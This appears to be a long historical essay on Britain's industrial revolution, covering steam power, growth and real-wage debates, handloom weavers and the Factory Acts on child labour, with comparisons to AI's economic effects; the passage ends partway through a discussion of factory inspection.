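# Industrialization as a cluster of social problems with one technological driver, and what it suggests about AI

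## What changed in nineteenth-century Britain, and what is a cluster with one driver?

Industrialization is the change from an economy of farms and hand trades to one in which powered machines do much of the work and most people live in towns. Britain industrialized first. Between about 1780 and 1914 it faced five problems that were either new or far larger than before: factory labour, child labour on a new scale, towns with very high death rates, popular unrest, and demands for the vote. Parliament responded to all five, mostly over decades. Writers on artificial intelligence now compare it to industrialization. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, argues that AI may change the economy as deeply as steam did, and that the history of steam suggests the full effects will take time.

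### Cotton, steam and railways

Mechanization, the replacement of hand work by powered machines, took hold first in cotton spinning. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s let one person work several spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, needed a waterwheel, so spinning moved out of cottages and into mills. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of both machines. Weaving was mechanized much later. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but manufacturers took decades to make such looms reliable and bought them in large numbers only from the 1820s.

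Most early mills ran on water. Steam engines had pumped out mines since the early 1700s, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769, yet the steam engine was a minor source of power for another two generations. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reproduces J. W. Kanefsky's estimates of the horsepower at work in Britain:

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
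| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 |

Steam matched water as a source of power only in 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent. Cost explains most of the delay. In a Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Higher steam pressure brought the cost down. Work that took 30 lb of coal in the engines before Watt took 12.5 lb in Watt's design, 5 lb in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb in those of the early twentieth. But high pressure required stronger boilers, and such engines did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

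Railways spread much faster. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the main trunk routes were in place and about 7,000 miles of track were open. The network eventually reached 20,000 miles. According to Crafts's figures, the capital invested in railways by 1855 equalled 30% of a year's national output.

Historians disagree about how far steam had spread beyond a few industries. Crafts found that mining and cotton had almost half of all steam power in 1870, while farming and most services barely used it. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) challenges that view by counting individual engines in Suffolk, a farming county, using newspapers, trade directories, local tax records and engine-makers' registers. The count came to 5,186 horsepower in use in 1870, compared with 1,792 in the government's Factory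 Return for the county. Much of the gap came from flour mills, which the Return did not cover, but the Return also missed places it should have covered. It listed three silk manufacturers, while a trade directory from the previous year listed fourteen. Scaled up to the whole United Kingdom, Bottomley's results imply 60% more steam capacity in 1870 than Kanefsky had estimated.

One county is weak evidence for a national total, though Bottomley chose cautious assumptions and left out portable engines. The revision mainly affects estimates for the middle of the century. Kanefsky's figure for 1800 comes from a separate count of engines, and Suffolk had none before that date. Steam power therefore still started late, but the revision changes the estimate of how many trades had adopted it by 1870.

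### Slow growth for the country, fast change for some places

Britain's economic growth rose more gradually during the industrial revolution than the name suggests or economic historians once thought. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that the economy grew by 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut that figure sharply in work of the 1980s and early 1990s, chiefly because the older series had used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation, and later research has upheld their revision. Using the newer data, *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) puts annual growth at 0.85% in 1760–1780, 1.48% in 1780–1800 and 1.62% in 1800–1830. Growth reached about 2.4% a year between 1830 and 1873, compared with 3.36% between 1950 and 1973. The revision is proportionally larger for total factor productivity, the part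 of growth that extra labour or capital cannot explain and that economists usually attribute to better methods. Its estimated growth in 1800–1830 is 0.19% a year, down from Feinstein's 1.3%.

Income per head grew even more slowly, because the population was rising fast. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that it grew by an average of 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, a rate at which income doubles in about 145 years. Even in the first half of the nineteenth century the rate was only 0.74%, slightly below the rates after the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century. The population had fallen in both earlier periods, which left more land and capital for each person. After 1800 the population grew by 1.34% a year, and income per head still rose. Britain also had fewer and milder years of shrinking output than other countries, and Broadberry thinks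 this resilience mattered more to its rise than any period of faster growth. Kishtainy notes that real wages lagged behind output per worker until about the middle of the nineteenth century.

Growth this modest is compatible with the upheaval that people at the time described, partly because a trade can transform the lives of the people in it while adding little to national growth. A trade that supplies a twentieth of national output and expands by 6% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points. Steam was also a small part of the economy. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital, and Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, some eighty years after Watt. Bottomley's higher count might raise the share of growth attributed to steam,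 but it would not raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which historians calculate from the output of farms, industries and services.

The change looks much quicker when measured sector by sector. Broadberry's figures show that industrial output grew by 3% a year between 1801 and 1851, more than quadrupling, while farm output rose by less than half. Industry's share of the labour force rose from 36% in 1801 to 46% in 1841, and agriculture's fell from 32% to 24%. Birmingham grew from 71,000 inhabitants in 1801 to 233,000 in 1851. National income per head rose by about 45% over the same half-century, so the national average would have been a very misleading guide to the strain on Birmingham.

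England was already unusually urban before steam mattered. Townspeople made up 13.4% of its population in 1700 and 24.0% in 1800, according to Szreter in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, while the average for the rest of Europe rose only from 9.2% to 9.5%. Szreter credits productive farming, which could feed the towns and release workers to them. In England and Wales, the urban share was 50.2% in 1851, according to A Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales, General Report with Appendices, Table 6*, and 77.0% in 1901, according to its *1921 Census of England and Wales, General Report with Appendices, Table 10*.

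The later figures in that series use a broader definition of urban than the earlier ones, counting many small places. On a similarly broad definition, about 35% of people in England and Wales already lived in towns in 1801, so the change in the first half of the century looks less abrupt than a jump from 24% to 50% suggests. The growth is clearer in absolute numbers, with about 3.1 million people living in towns in 1801, 9 million in 1851 and 25 million in 1901.

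### The state in 1800

The government that had to deal with all this was old, local and mostly amateur. Hereditary peers and bishops sat in the unelected House of Lords, which could block bills. The House of Commons was elected, but the right to vote depended on property and local custom. Some boroughs with a handful of voters elected whomever a patron chose, while Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. Szreter estimates that only about 20% of men could vote even after the first Reform Act extended the vote to more men in 1832. Until 1828, the law also barred Protestants outside the Church of England from civil office, including many of the leading men in the new industrial towns.

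Unpaid magistrates, mostly from the landed gentry, ran the counties outside London. Below the county, the parish was the smallest unit of church and civil government, and it had a vestry, or meeting of parishioners. The older towns had corporations whose members usually chose their own successors. A royal commission reported in 1835 that these corporations "neither possess nor deserve the confidence or respect" of the people they governed. Newly grown towns often had no corporation and, like villages, depended on the vestry and the county magistrates.

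Residents who wanted paving, lighting, drains or watchmen therefore went to Parliament for a private act, which typically set up a body of improvement commissioners for that one purpose. *Government in Nineteenth Century Great Britain* (Abramovitz and Eliasberg, 1957) cites an 1834 official inquiry that found 708 such local acts in operation in the boroughs, 580 of them passed since 1760. So people noticed the needs of growing towns early, but addressed them one town and one service at a time.

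Central government had very few civilian staff. From the earliest usable census figures, for 1851, Abramovitz and Eliasberg count 254,000 government employees. Over 70% were in the armed forces, and only 17%, or about 43,000, were civilians working for central government, even after the penny post of 1840 had enlarged the Post Office. Central spending was about £18 million in 1791. The growth rates that Abramovitz and Eliasberg give for each part of the budget imply that nearly all of this went to the armed forces and interest on the national debt, which left little for civilian administration.

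Poor relief was the main exception. Every parish taxed property to support its poor, local officials paid out the money, and magistrates made sure they did. Szreter describes the system as working throughout England by the middle of the seventeenth century, with no equal in Europe, and credits it with helping to make England the first nation free of deaths from famine. By the early nineteenth century it cost about 2% of national income. The system relied on officials knowing who lived in the parish. They lost track in the fast-growing towns, because church registers missed the many newcomers who worshipped elsewhere and some of the poor hid from the authorities for fear of being sent back to their home parish. Britain in 1800 thus had better social protection than its neighbours, but the system was built for a population small enough for officials to keep track of.

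### Driver, cluster and response lag

A driver is an underlying change to which people trace several social problems. Mechanized industry is the candidate for the nineteenth century, and advanced AI is a candidate for the present one. A cluster is a set of problems that arrive in the same period and compete for the attention of the same decision-makers. The response lag is the time between when a problem is publicly documented and when an effective remedy is in force.

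Problems form a cluster when the same few ministers, members of Parliament and magistrates have to deal with all of them in the same years. Calling mechanization the driver adds a causal claim, roughly that without it the problems would not have come, or would have come later or been smaller. Britain's problems could have formed a cluster even if that claim is false, because population growth, war and bad harvests could also have caused trouble in the same decades. Whether they did is an open question.

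The length of the response lag depends heavily on what counts as an effective response. Official reports exposed the state of the towns in the early 1840s, and Parliament passed a Public Health Act about six years later, in 1848. But most of that act was optional for local authorities, and Abramovitz and Eliasberg say the act of 1875 fixed this weakness. The lag is more than thirty years if measured to 1875. The later date is better because an act that a town may ignore does little for its residents.

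People at the time had names for the cluster. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle opened his pamphlet *Chartism* (1839) with a chapter on the "Condition-of-England Question". Chartism was the mass movement of working people for the vote, then at its first peak. Carlyle treated its torchlit meetings, trade-union violence in Glasgow, riots in Birmingham and the burning of farmers' ricks in the south as symptoms of one disease, and thought it would do no good to suppress them one at a time. In France and the German states, writers of the 1830s and 1840s used "the social question" in much the same way, to cover poverty, factory work, bad housing and the fear of revolt.

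Carlyle's writing is good evidence that an observer living through these events saw one problem in many forms, but weaker evidence that the problem had a single technological driver. Rick-burning was a rural protest, and Carlyle put much of the blame on a ruling class that had left the poor to the market, so he was complaining about government more than about machines.

The main dates of the five problems overlap as follows:

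| Problem | Dates |
| --- | --- |
| Factory labour | 1771, Arkwright's mill at Cromford; 1847, Ten Hours Act; 1867, Factory Acts reach most large workplaces outside textiles |
| Child labour | 1802, first Factory Act; 1833, first factory inspectors; 1880, compulsory schooling from five to ten |
| Deadly towns | 1831–32, first cholera epidemic; 1848 and 1875, Public Health Acts |
| Unrest | 1811, machine-breaking by the Luddites begins; 1819, Peterloo killings in Manchester; 1839, 1842 and 1848, Chartist petitions |
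| The vote | 1832, 1867 and 1884, Reform Acts |

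## What did machines and factories do to adult work and wages?

The effect of machines on adult workers is clearest in cotton, because its weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament and committees gathered evidence on their pay over several decades. The industry grew from about 1% of national income in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13. Handloom weavers prospered for about twenty years, then fell into poverty while the industry kept growing.

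### The rise and fall of the handloom weaver

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 lb of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) estimates that it took 2,000 hours with Crompton's mule in 1780 and 300 hours with the power-assisted mules of about 1795. Women who spun at home could not compete, and their households lost an income. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) blames this loss, more than high birth rates, for the poverty among farm labourers' families that worried people at the time.

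Weaving still needed a person at every loom, and cheap yarn created far more of it. The work was easy to learn and took little money to start, so thousands came into the trade, many of them former spinners. In round numbers, Allen's estimates show how the trade grew and then shrank:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – |
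| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | 97% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed well before their employment did. According to figures the statistician George Wood published in 1910, a weaver earned 75 old pence a week in 1770, 276 in 1805, 99 in 1820 and 75 again in 1830. Employers paid by the piece, so incomes varied a good deal around these averages. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a week's earnings bought 281 lb of food in 1797–1804 and 103 lb in 1818–25, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers who gave evidence had a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point to matching accounts from people with no sympathy for them. Weavers also reportedly went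 from working four days a week in the good years to working six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day, by the 1830s.

Crowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably explains more of the early fall in British weavers' earnings than machines do. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 25 in 1819. The war with France ended in those years and soldiers came home looking for work, and the number of weavers grew by 30% between 1806 and 1820. The usual explanation is the power loom. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, states that the loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed as a result. The dates fit this poorly, because most of the fall in money earnings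 came before 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. The power loom better explains why earnings never recovered. By 1833 the Colne family earned 12 shillings, and manufacturers had about seven times as many power looms as in 1820.

Allen argues that the power loom came into use because hand weavers had become so expensive during the good years. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on his loom and never made it pay. The first commercially successful one, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. Allen calculates that a power loom, used with a new machine that prepared the yarn, needed only 33 passes a minute to undercut hand weavers. If weavers had still earned as little relative to building labourers as they did around 1770, it would have needed about 70, a speed that manufacturers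 reached only around 1820. His calculation covers a single type of cloth, but the Irish linen industry provides some independent support. Linen manufacturers in Ulster, where wages were low, still used hand looms in the 1840s. They turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine deaths and emigration had pushed wages up.

The number of handloom weavers stayed at about 240,000 until 1831, long after their pay had collapsed. Some accepted less money because they disliked the mills, but most had few other openings. In 1820 cotton mills employed 126,000 people, only 11,000 of them in weaving, and mill owners preferred women and children, who cost less. No other trade in Lancashire was growing fast enough to employ the weavers.

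### Why output per worker can rise without wages

Economists generally expect pay to follow the marginal product of labour, which is what one more worker would add to output. Output per worker is an average, and it can rise while the marginal product falls. For example, ten weavers at ten hand looms might make ten pieces of cloth a week. The owner then replaces the hand looms with eight power looms, which four attendants can keep running, and output doubles to twenty pieces. Output per worker has risen from one piece to five. But a fifth attendant would have no loom to tend and would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one, and the six weavers who were replaced need work.

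The same point holds for a whole economy. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income:

wage = labour's share × output per worker

Automation, meaning machines taking over tasks people used to do, raises output per worker and lowers labour's share of output. If that share falls from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep the wage the same.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers can still gain from automation under certain conditions. Automation can make a related kind of work more valuable, as spinning machines did for weavers. The power loom had no such effect, because machines already did most of the spinning, and clothing was too small a part of household budgets for cheaper cloth to free much spending for other trades. Creating new tasks that people do better than machines helps workers more, because it directly raises labour's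 share of income. Railways and heavy industry created many such tasks in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, though Acemoglu and Johnson think they became widespread only after about 1850.

They also argue that workers need bargaining power, because an employer who gains from a machine need not share the gain. On their account, British workers in the 1810s found few new tasks outside the mills and little extra hiring in related trades. They had no right to bargain collectively, and most men could not vote.

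While weavers' pay was falling, the economist David Ricardo came to doubt that machines always helped workers. He did not mention that machinery might harm them in the first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817), and in a letter that year he rejected John Barton's argument that it could. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", saying that his opinions had changed considerably. He now argued that an employer who spends money on a machine has less left for wages, and that profits can hold up while total output and the demand for labour fall. On this argument, workers who feared machines were not simply mistaken. Ricardo still thought Britain should not discourage machinery, because he expected capital to move abroad if it did.

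Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, sat on a committee on poor relief and heard a great deal about low wages. They acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial. In his chapter, Ricardo reasons from an imaginary capitalist rather than from conditions in Lancashire, and his argument resembles the one he had rejected in 1817.

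### Engels' pause

The weavers were a very large trade, but only one, so we need national averages to tell whether British workers as a whole missed out. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class in 1844 described industrialists growing rich while workers stayed poor. Allen calculated output per worker by dividing Crafts and Harley's estimates of national output by the number of people in work. For wages, he used Charles Feinstein's average earnings for manual workers, adjusted for consumer prices. He raised these by a constant 14% to cover salaried staff and the self-employed, which changes the level of the wage but not its growth. The output estimates cover only 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860. Allen filled in the years between, so his series cannot show short booms and slumps.

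He reports that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow.

Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. In his model, employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. He puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that if labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more labour per unit of capital. New technology and a growing population therefore both required more mills, machines, houses and roads. Capital became scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, while landlords saved about 14%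 of their income and capitalists about 20%, so the shift of income towards profits paid for more investment. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

Allen tested the model by changing its assumptions. Without faster technical progress, it produced no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, wages kept pace with output fairly well. But the population grew as fast after 1860 as before, and wages still rose, so he concludes that population growth alone had not held them down.

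This account has different policy implications from Acemoglu and Johnson's. In Allen's model, the pause ends by itself once enough capital has accumulated, without votes, unions or new kinds of work. He argues that wages could not have kept pace earlier, because the economy needed the savings that came from profits. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, employers and governments could have shared the gains sooner, and nothing guaranteed that the pause would end.

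### How large was the pause?

Economic historians dispute both of Allen's headline numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the output figure by Allen's own method and got 39% rather than 46%. He also pointed out that the 12% comes from Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*. With the price index that Allen himself preferred, the same earnings grew by 18%. Two other series show much larger gains:

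| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark and Feinstein largely agree on how much money workers earned but disagree about prices after 1815, especially the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used recorded prices of a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. He attributed the gap that opened between bread and wheat prices to better milling, more competition and the end in 1757 of a system under which magistrates set bakers' margins. Acemoglu and Johnson reviewed the exchange and side with Allen. His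 case on bread is stronger, since he had actual prices and Clark had no direct evidence that quality fell. Allen adds that even Clark's series shows a pause in real wage growth, though a milder one.

Most series of annual incomes start from daily wages and assume how many days people worked each year, which nobody knows well. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that the older method understates incomes during the industrial revolution. They attribute growth to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more, so part of the gain in their series may reflect more work rather than higher daily pay.

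Crafts's most important objection concerns labour's share of income. Wages can be measured against workers' living costs or against the price of what workers produce. These prices diverged because Britain exported much of its cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food. Using newer data, Crafts found that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%, wages measured against living costs by 27.1%, and wages measured against the price of national output by 39.8%. Only the last of these is suitable for calculating labour's share, and Allen did not have the price data for it. Crafts finds that labour's share was 61.0% in 1770, 55.8% in 1800 and 59.2% in 1840, whereas Allen had it falling from 56.5% to 49.0% over the whole period. Profits did take a growing share of national income in Crafts's figures, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

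This mainly weakens Allen's explanation. Workers' buying power still lagged behind output, as he described, but he fitted his model to a fall in labour's share that may not have happened. Crafts also thinks slow wage growth was a fair result given how fast the population was growing, at 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Based on how wages had responded to population growth in earlier centuries, he estimates that growth this fast would once have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 11.6%.

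In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the optimists' case in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. ITIF objects to commentators who predict another Engels' pause from AI. It argues that workers did not wait fifty years for gains, that labour's share barely changed, and that war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth limited what there was to share. The points about labour's share and productivity match Crafts's findings. For wages, however, ITIF relies on a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, who concluded that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein's later work cut that estimate sharply. ITIF also dismisses the term "Engels' pause" because of Engels's politics, although Allen coined it, and does not discuss the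 handloom weavers.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *Predictive Modeling the Past* (Paker, Stephenson and Wallis, 2025, revised February 2026) uses machine learning to fill gaps in English wage records from 1200 to 1900. Better wage records would help with the problem Humphries and Weisdorf raised, but Clark and Feinstein disagree mostly about prices.

The evidence strongly supports the pessimists about the weavers, whose real earnings collapsed on every price index. Historians also broadly agree that average real wages were stagnant until 1815, and most of the series in the table show them growing more slowly than output over the whole period. The optimists are right that the gap between output and wage growth was smaller than the figures of 46% and 12% suggest. Crafts's evidence that labour kept roughly its old share of national income is also better than Allen's evidence that it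 did not. Most historians agree that real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, by which time a weaver who had started work in 1800 was most of the way through a working life.

### Life under the factory clock

Many workers objected most to losing control over how they worked when they entered the mills, a loss that wage series don't measure. A handloom weaver decided when to start and stop and how hard to work each day. Some sold finished cloth rather than their labour, which made them closer to small traders than to employees. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, described families who worked together around the loom, talking and singing, and chose when to eat.

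Mill workers had to keep pace with the engine for the hours the owner set, usually 12 to 14 a day. Overseers fined them for arriving late or leaving their machines. These rules helped make the early power loom profitable. Horrocks's loom was slower than a good hand weaver, but Allen counts the longer working day and the lower pay of the women who ran it among the reasons it could compete.

In 1820 handloom weavers earned about a fifth less than mill workers, yet few moved to the mills. The difference in pay is a poor measure of how much they valued their independence, because many could not have found a mill job even if they had wanted one. Those who did get in had trouble leaving, since mill owners in the same area commonly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbour's mill.

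### What Parliament did

Parliament's Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay or shorter hours, and magistrates could jail offenders for up to three months without a jury trial. The 1800 act also banned agreements among employers, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that the government did not enforce this ban.

The cotton weavers asked for a legal minimum wage instead. The House of Commons rejected a bill for one in 1808, and weavers around Manchester went on strike. After further petitions, a Commons committee replied in 1811 that Parliament should not interfere in bargains between employers and workers. A 1563 law still allowed magistrates to fix wages, but when weavers tried to use it, Parliament repealed the relevant clauses in 1813. Some angry workers broke machines.

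Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, after a campaign by the radical tailor Francis Place and the MP Joseph Hume. A wave of strikes followed, and a new act in 1825 reversed part of the repeal. Workers could still bargain together over wages and hours, but "molesting" or "obstructing" others remained a crime, and magistrates interpreted those words broadly.

This did little for the weavers, who worked in scattered cottages and could not easily stop newcomers from undercutting them. The committee that collected the food figures in 1835 supported regulating their pay, but the Commons refused. The government then appointed a royal commission, which investigated the trade from 1837 to 1841. Nassau Senior, an economist who opposed wage regulation, largely wrote its report. The commission confirmed the poverty, blamed it on too many weavers competing for too little work, and rejected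 a minimum wage. It recommended cheaper food and better education, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By 1845 the trade had lost most of its weavers.

Trade unions gained secure legal standing only in the 1870s. The Trade Union Act of 1871 protected their funds and stopped courts from treating them as criminal merely because they restrained trade, but a companion act kept harsh penalties for picketing. Two acts of 1875 legalized peaceful picketing and ended the law of master and servant. Under that law, a worker who broke a contract could go to prison, while an employer who broke one owed only damages.

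Legal bargaining rights came too late to have ended the pause, because real wages had already been rising for more than thirty years by 1871. Unions may have won members better pay before the law fully protected them, and the laws of the 1870s may have helped workers keep later gains. The response lag for workers' bargaining rights was sixty-seven years, measured from the minimum-wage bill of 1808 to the acts of 1875. The handloom weavers never got a remedy, and by 1860 only about 10,000 of them were left.

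## Why did it take decades to get young children out of the mills?

Lancashire's mill owners took on few of the displaced handloom weavers but readily hired children. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites an 1819 parliamentary paper in which 4.5% of cotton workers were under ten and 54.5% were under 19. By her own count for 1833, children under 13 made up roughly 10–20% of the workforce in cotton, wool, flax and silk mills. Parliament passed its first Factory Act in 1802, but the number of young children in textile mills did not fall sharply until the late 1830s. Most other trades had no limits on child labour until the 1860s.

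### Why mills wanted children and families sent them

Children worked long before factories existed. They spun thread, minded animals and weeded fields, and many served apprenticeships in other people's households. Master sweeps sent boys as young as four up chimneys, and a 1788 act to help these boys was the first British law to protect children at work. Even in 1851, mills were not the largest employers of children. That year's census counted 82,259 boys under 15 working as farm labourers, 43,922 as messengers and 33,228 in cotton. Among girls of the same age, 58,933 were domestic servants and 37,058 worked in cotton.

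Owners of the first water-powered mills needed many workers in places where few people lived. They took orphans and pauper children from the parishes as apprentices, and gave them food and lodging instead of wages. Around 1784, apprentices made up about a third of the workers in country mills, and 80–90% in some. Steam power later let owners build mills in towns, where they could hire the children of local families.

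Children were cheap to employ, and managers found them obedient and unlikely to form unions. The new machines had also split skilled work into simple steps, and some were built low, which made them easier for a small person to tend. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) adds that adults without factory experience were relatively unproductive in the early mills. As more people grew up with factory work, owners could hire experienced adults instead.

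The best evidence on families comes from Jane Humphries, who collected 617 autobiographies by working men. Humphries (2019), in *History from Underneath*, compares them with accounts of the lives of 227 working women. Many of the writers recorded when they started work and how long they had spent at school:

| Year of birth | Boys' average age at starting work | Girls' average age at starting work | Boys' years at school | Girls' years at school |
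| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1791 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1791–1820 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1821–1850 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1851–1878 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1879–1892 | – | 13.1 | – | 7.4 |

The averages for boys come from 91 to 160 memoirs each, and those for girls from only 19 to 41. People who wrote their life stories were also unusual, though Humphries thinks this matters less for the women, who mostly wrote for their children. The sample's great advantage is that it covers farms, workshops and domestic service as well as mills.

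Many of these children went to work because their father could not support the family. About a third of the boys probably grew up without a father, or with one who provided nothing because he was ill, drank or had left. Others had fathers in steady work whose wages were too low to support a large family. In Humphries's statistical analysis, boys started work about six weeks earlier for each additional child in the family. The analysis explains only about a tenth of the variation in starting ages, so much else must have mattered, including what jobs were available nearby.

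Humphries explained in a VoxEU article that even young children could earn 10–20% of a man's wage, and teenage boys could earn more than their mothers. A mother with small children therefore had good reason to stay at home and send her eldest son to work. He gave her his pay, and she spent it on food for the family.

Clark Nardinelli argued in 1990 that if families could refuse this work and still chose it, they must have preferred it to the alternatives. Humphries, in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution*, raises the possibility of a trap in which child labour pulls down adult wages, so more parents need their children's earnings and send still more children to work. Families might be better off if they all kept their children at home, but none could afford to do so alone. A legal ban could solve that problem. Nardinelli's argument is weakest for the pauper apprentices,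 because parish officials chose for them.

### The Factory Acts and their loopholes

Manchester magistrates and a local doctor, Thomas Percival, were already calling for limits on children's work in 1784, after an outbreak of fever near the town's mills. Parliament took up the problem one piece at a time. In his preface to Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, the reformer Sidney Webb wrote that each statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". He thought nothing more ambitious would have passed the House of Commons. The main acts were as follows:

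| Act | Who it covered | Main limits | Who enforced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1802 | Pauper apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day; an end to night work | Unpaid visitors appointed by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | No dedicated officials |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | No work under 9; 9 hours a day and 48 a week under 13; 12 hours a day from 13 to 17; no night work | Four salaried inspectors |
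| 1844 | The same group, plus women | No work under 8; 6½ hours a day under 13; 12 hours for women and those aged 13 to 17 | Inspectors, helped by surgeons they appointed |
| 1847 | Women and those aged 13 to 17 in textile mills | 10 hours a day | Inspectors |
| 1867 | Most large workplaces outside textiles, and small workshops under a companion act | No work under 8; half-time work under 13 | Inspectors for factories; local authorities for workshops |
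| 1878 | Factories and workshops under a single law | No work under 10; half-time work until 13 or 14 | Inspectors |

Sir Robert Peel the elder, a cotton manufacturer who employed apprentices, promoted the 1802 act. It required magistrates to appoint two visitors a year to check the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, many counties did this at first but later appointed fewer, visitors rarely sent in reports, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Some visitors were [acquaintances of the owners]. The act also did not cover children who lived with their parents, and steam power was bringing more of them into the mills.

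The 1819 act covered these children, but only in cotton mills, and no official had the job of enforcing it. Acts in 1825 and 1831 did not solve the enforcement problem. UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* acknowledges that owners had evaded the earlier laws partly because there were no proper officers to enforce them.

Campaigners in the early 1830s wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. They expected adults' hours to fall as well, because a mill could not run without its young workers. A royal commission proposed stricter limits for younger children only, so that owners could use two sets of children in shifts and keep the adults at work. Parliament largely followed this plan in 1833. It made an exception for silk mills, which relied most heavily on children. These mills could employ children under nine and work those under 13 for ten hours a day.

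Inspectors then had to establish a child's age. Civil registration of births in England and Wales began only in 1837, so most working children had no official record of when they were born. Under the 1833 act, a surgeon had to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. A tall eight-year-old could pass, and parents could choose any surgeon in the neighbourhood. From 1844, only surgeons appointed for the purpose could issue certificates.

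Checking children's hours was harder still. Anyone could see how long a mill was running, but not how long each child had worked. *Factory bill* quotes one inspector's remark that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". A mill could legally run all day with two sets of children, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Some owners instead used "false relays", sending children out for a few hours and calling them back later. An inspector who found a boy at his machine at seven in the evening could not easily tell whether he had started at noon or at dawn.

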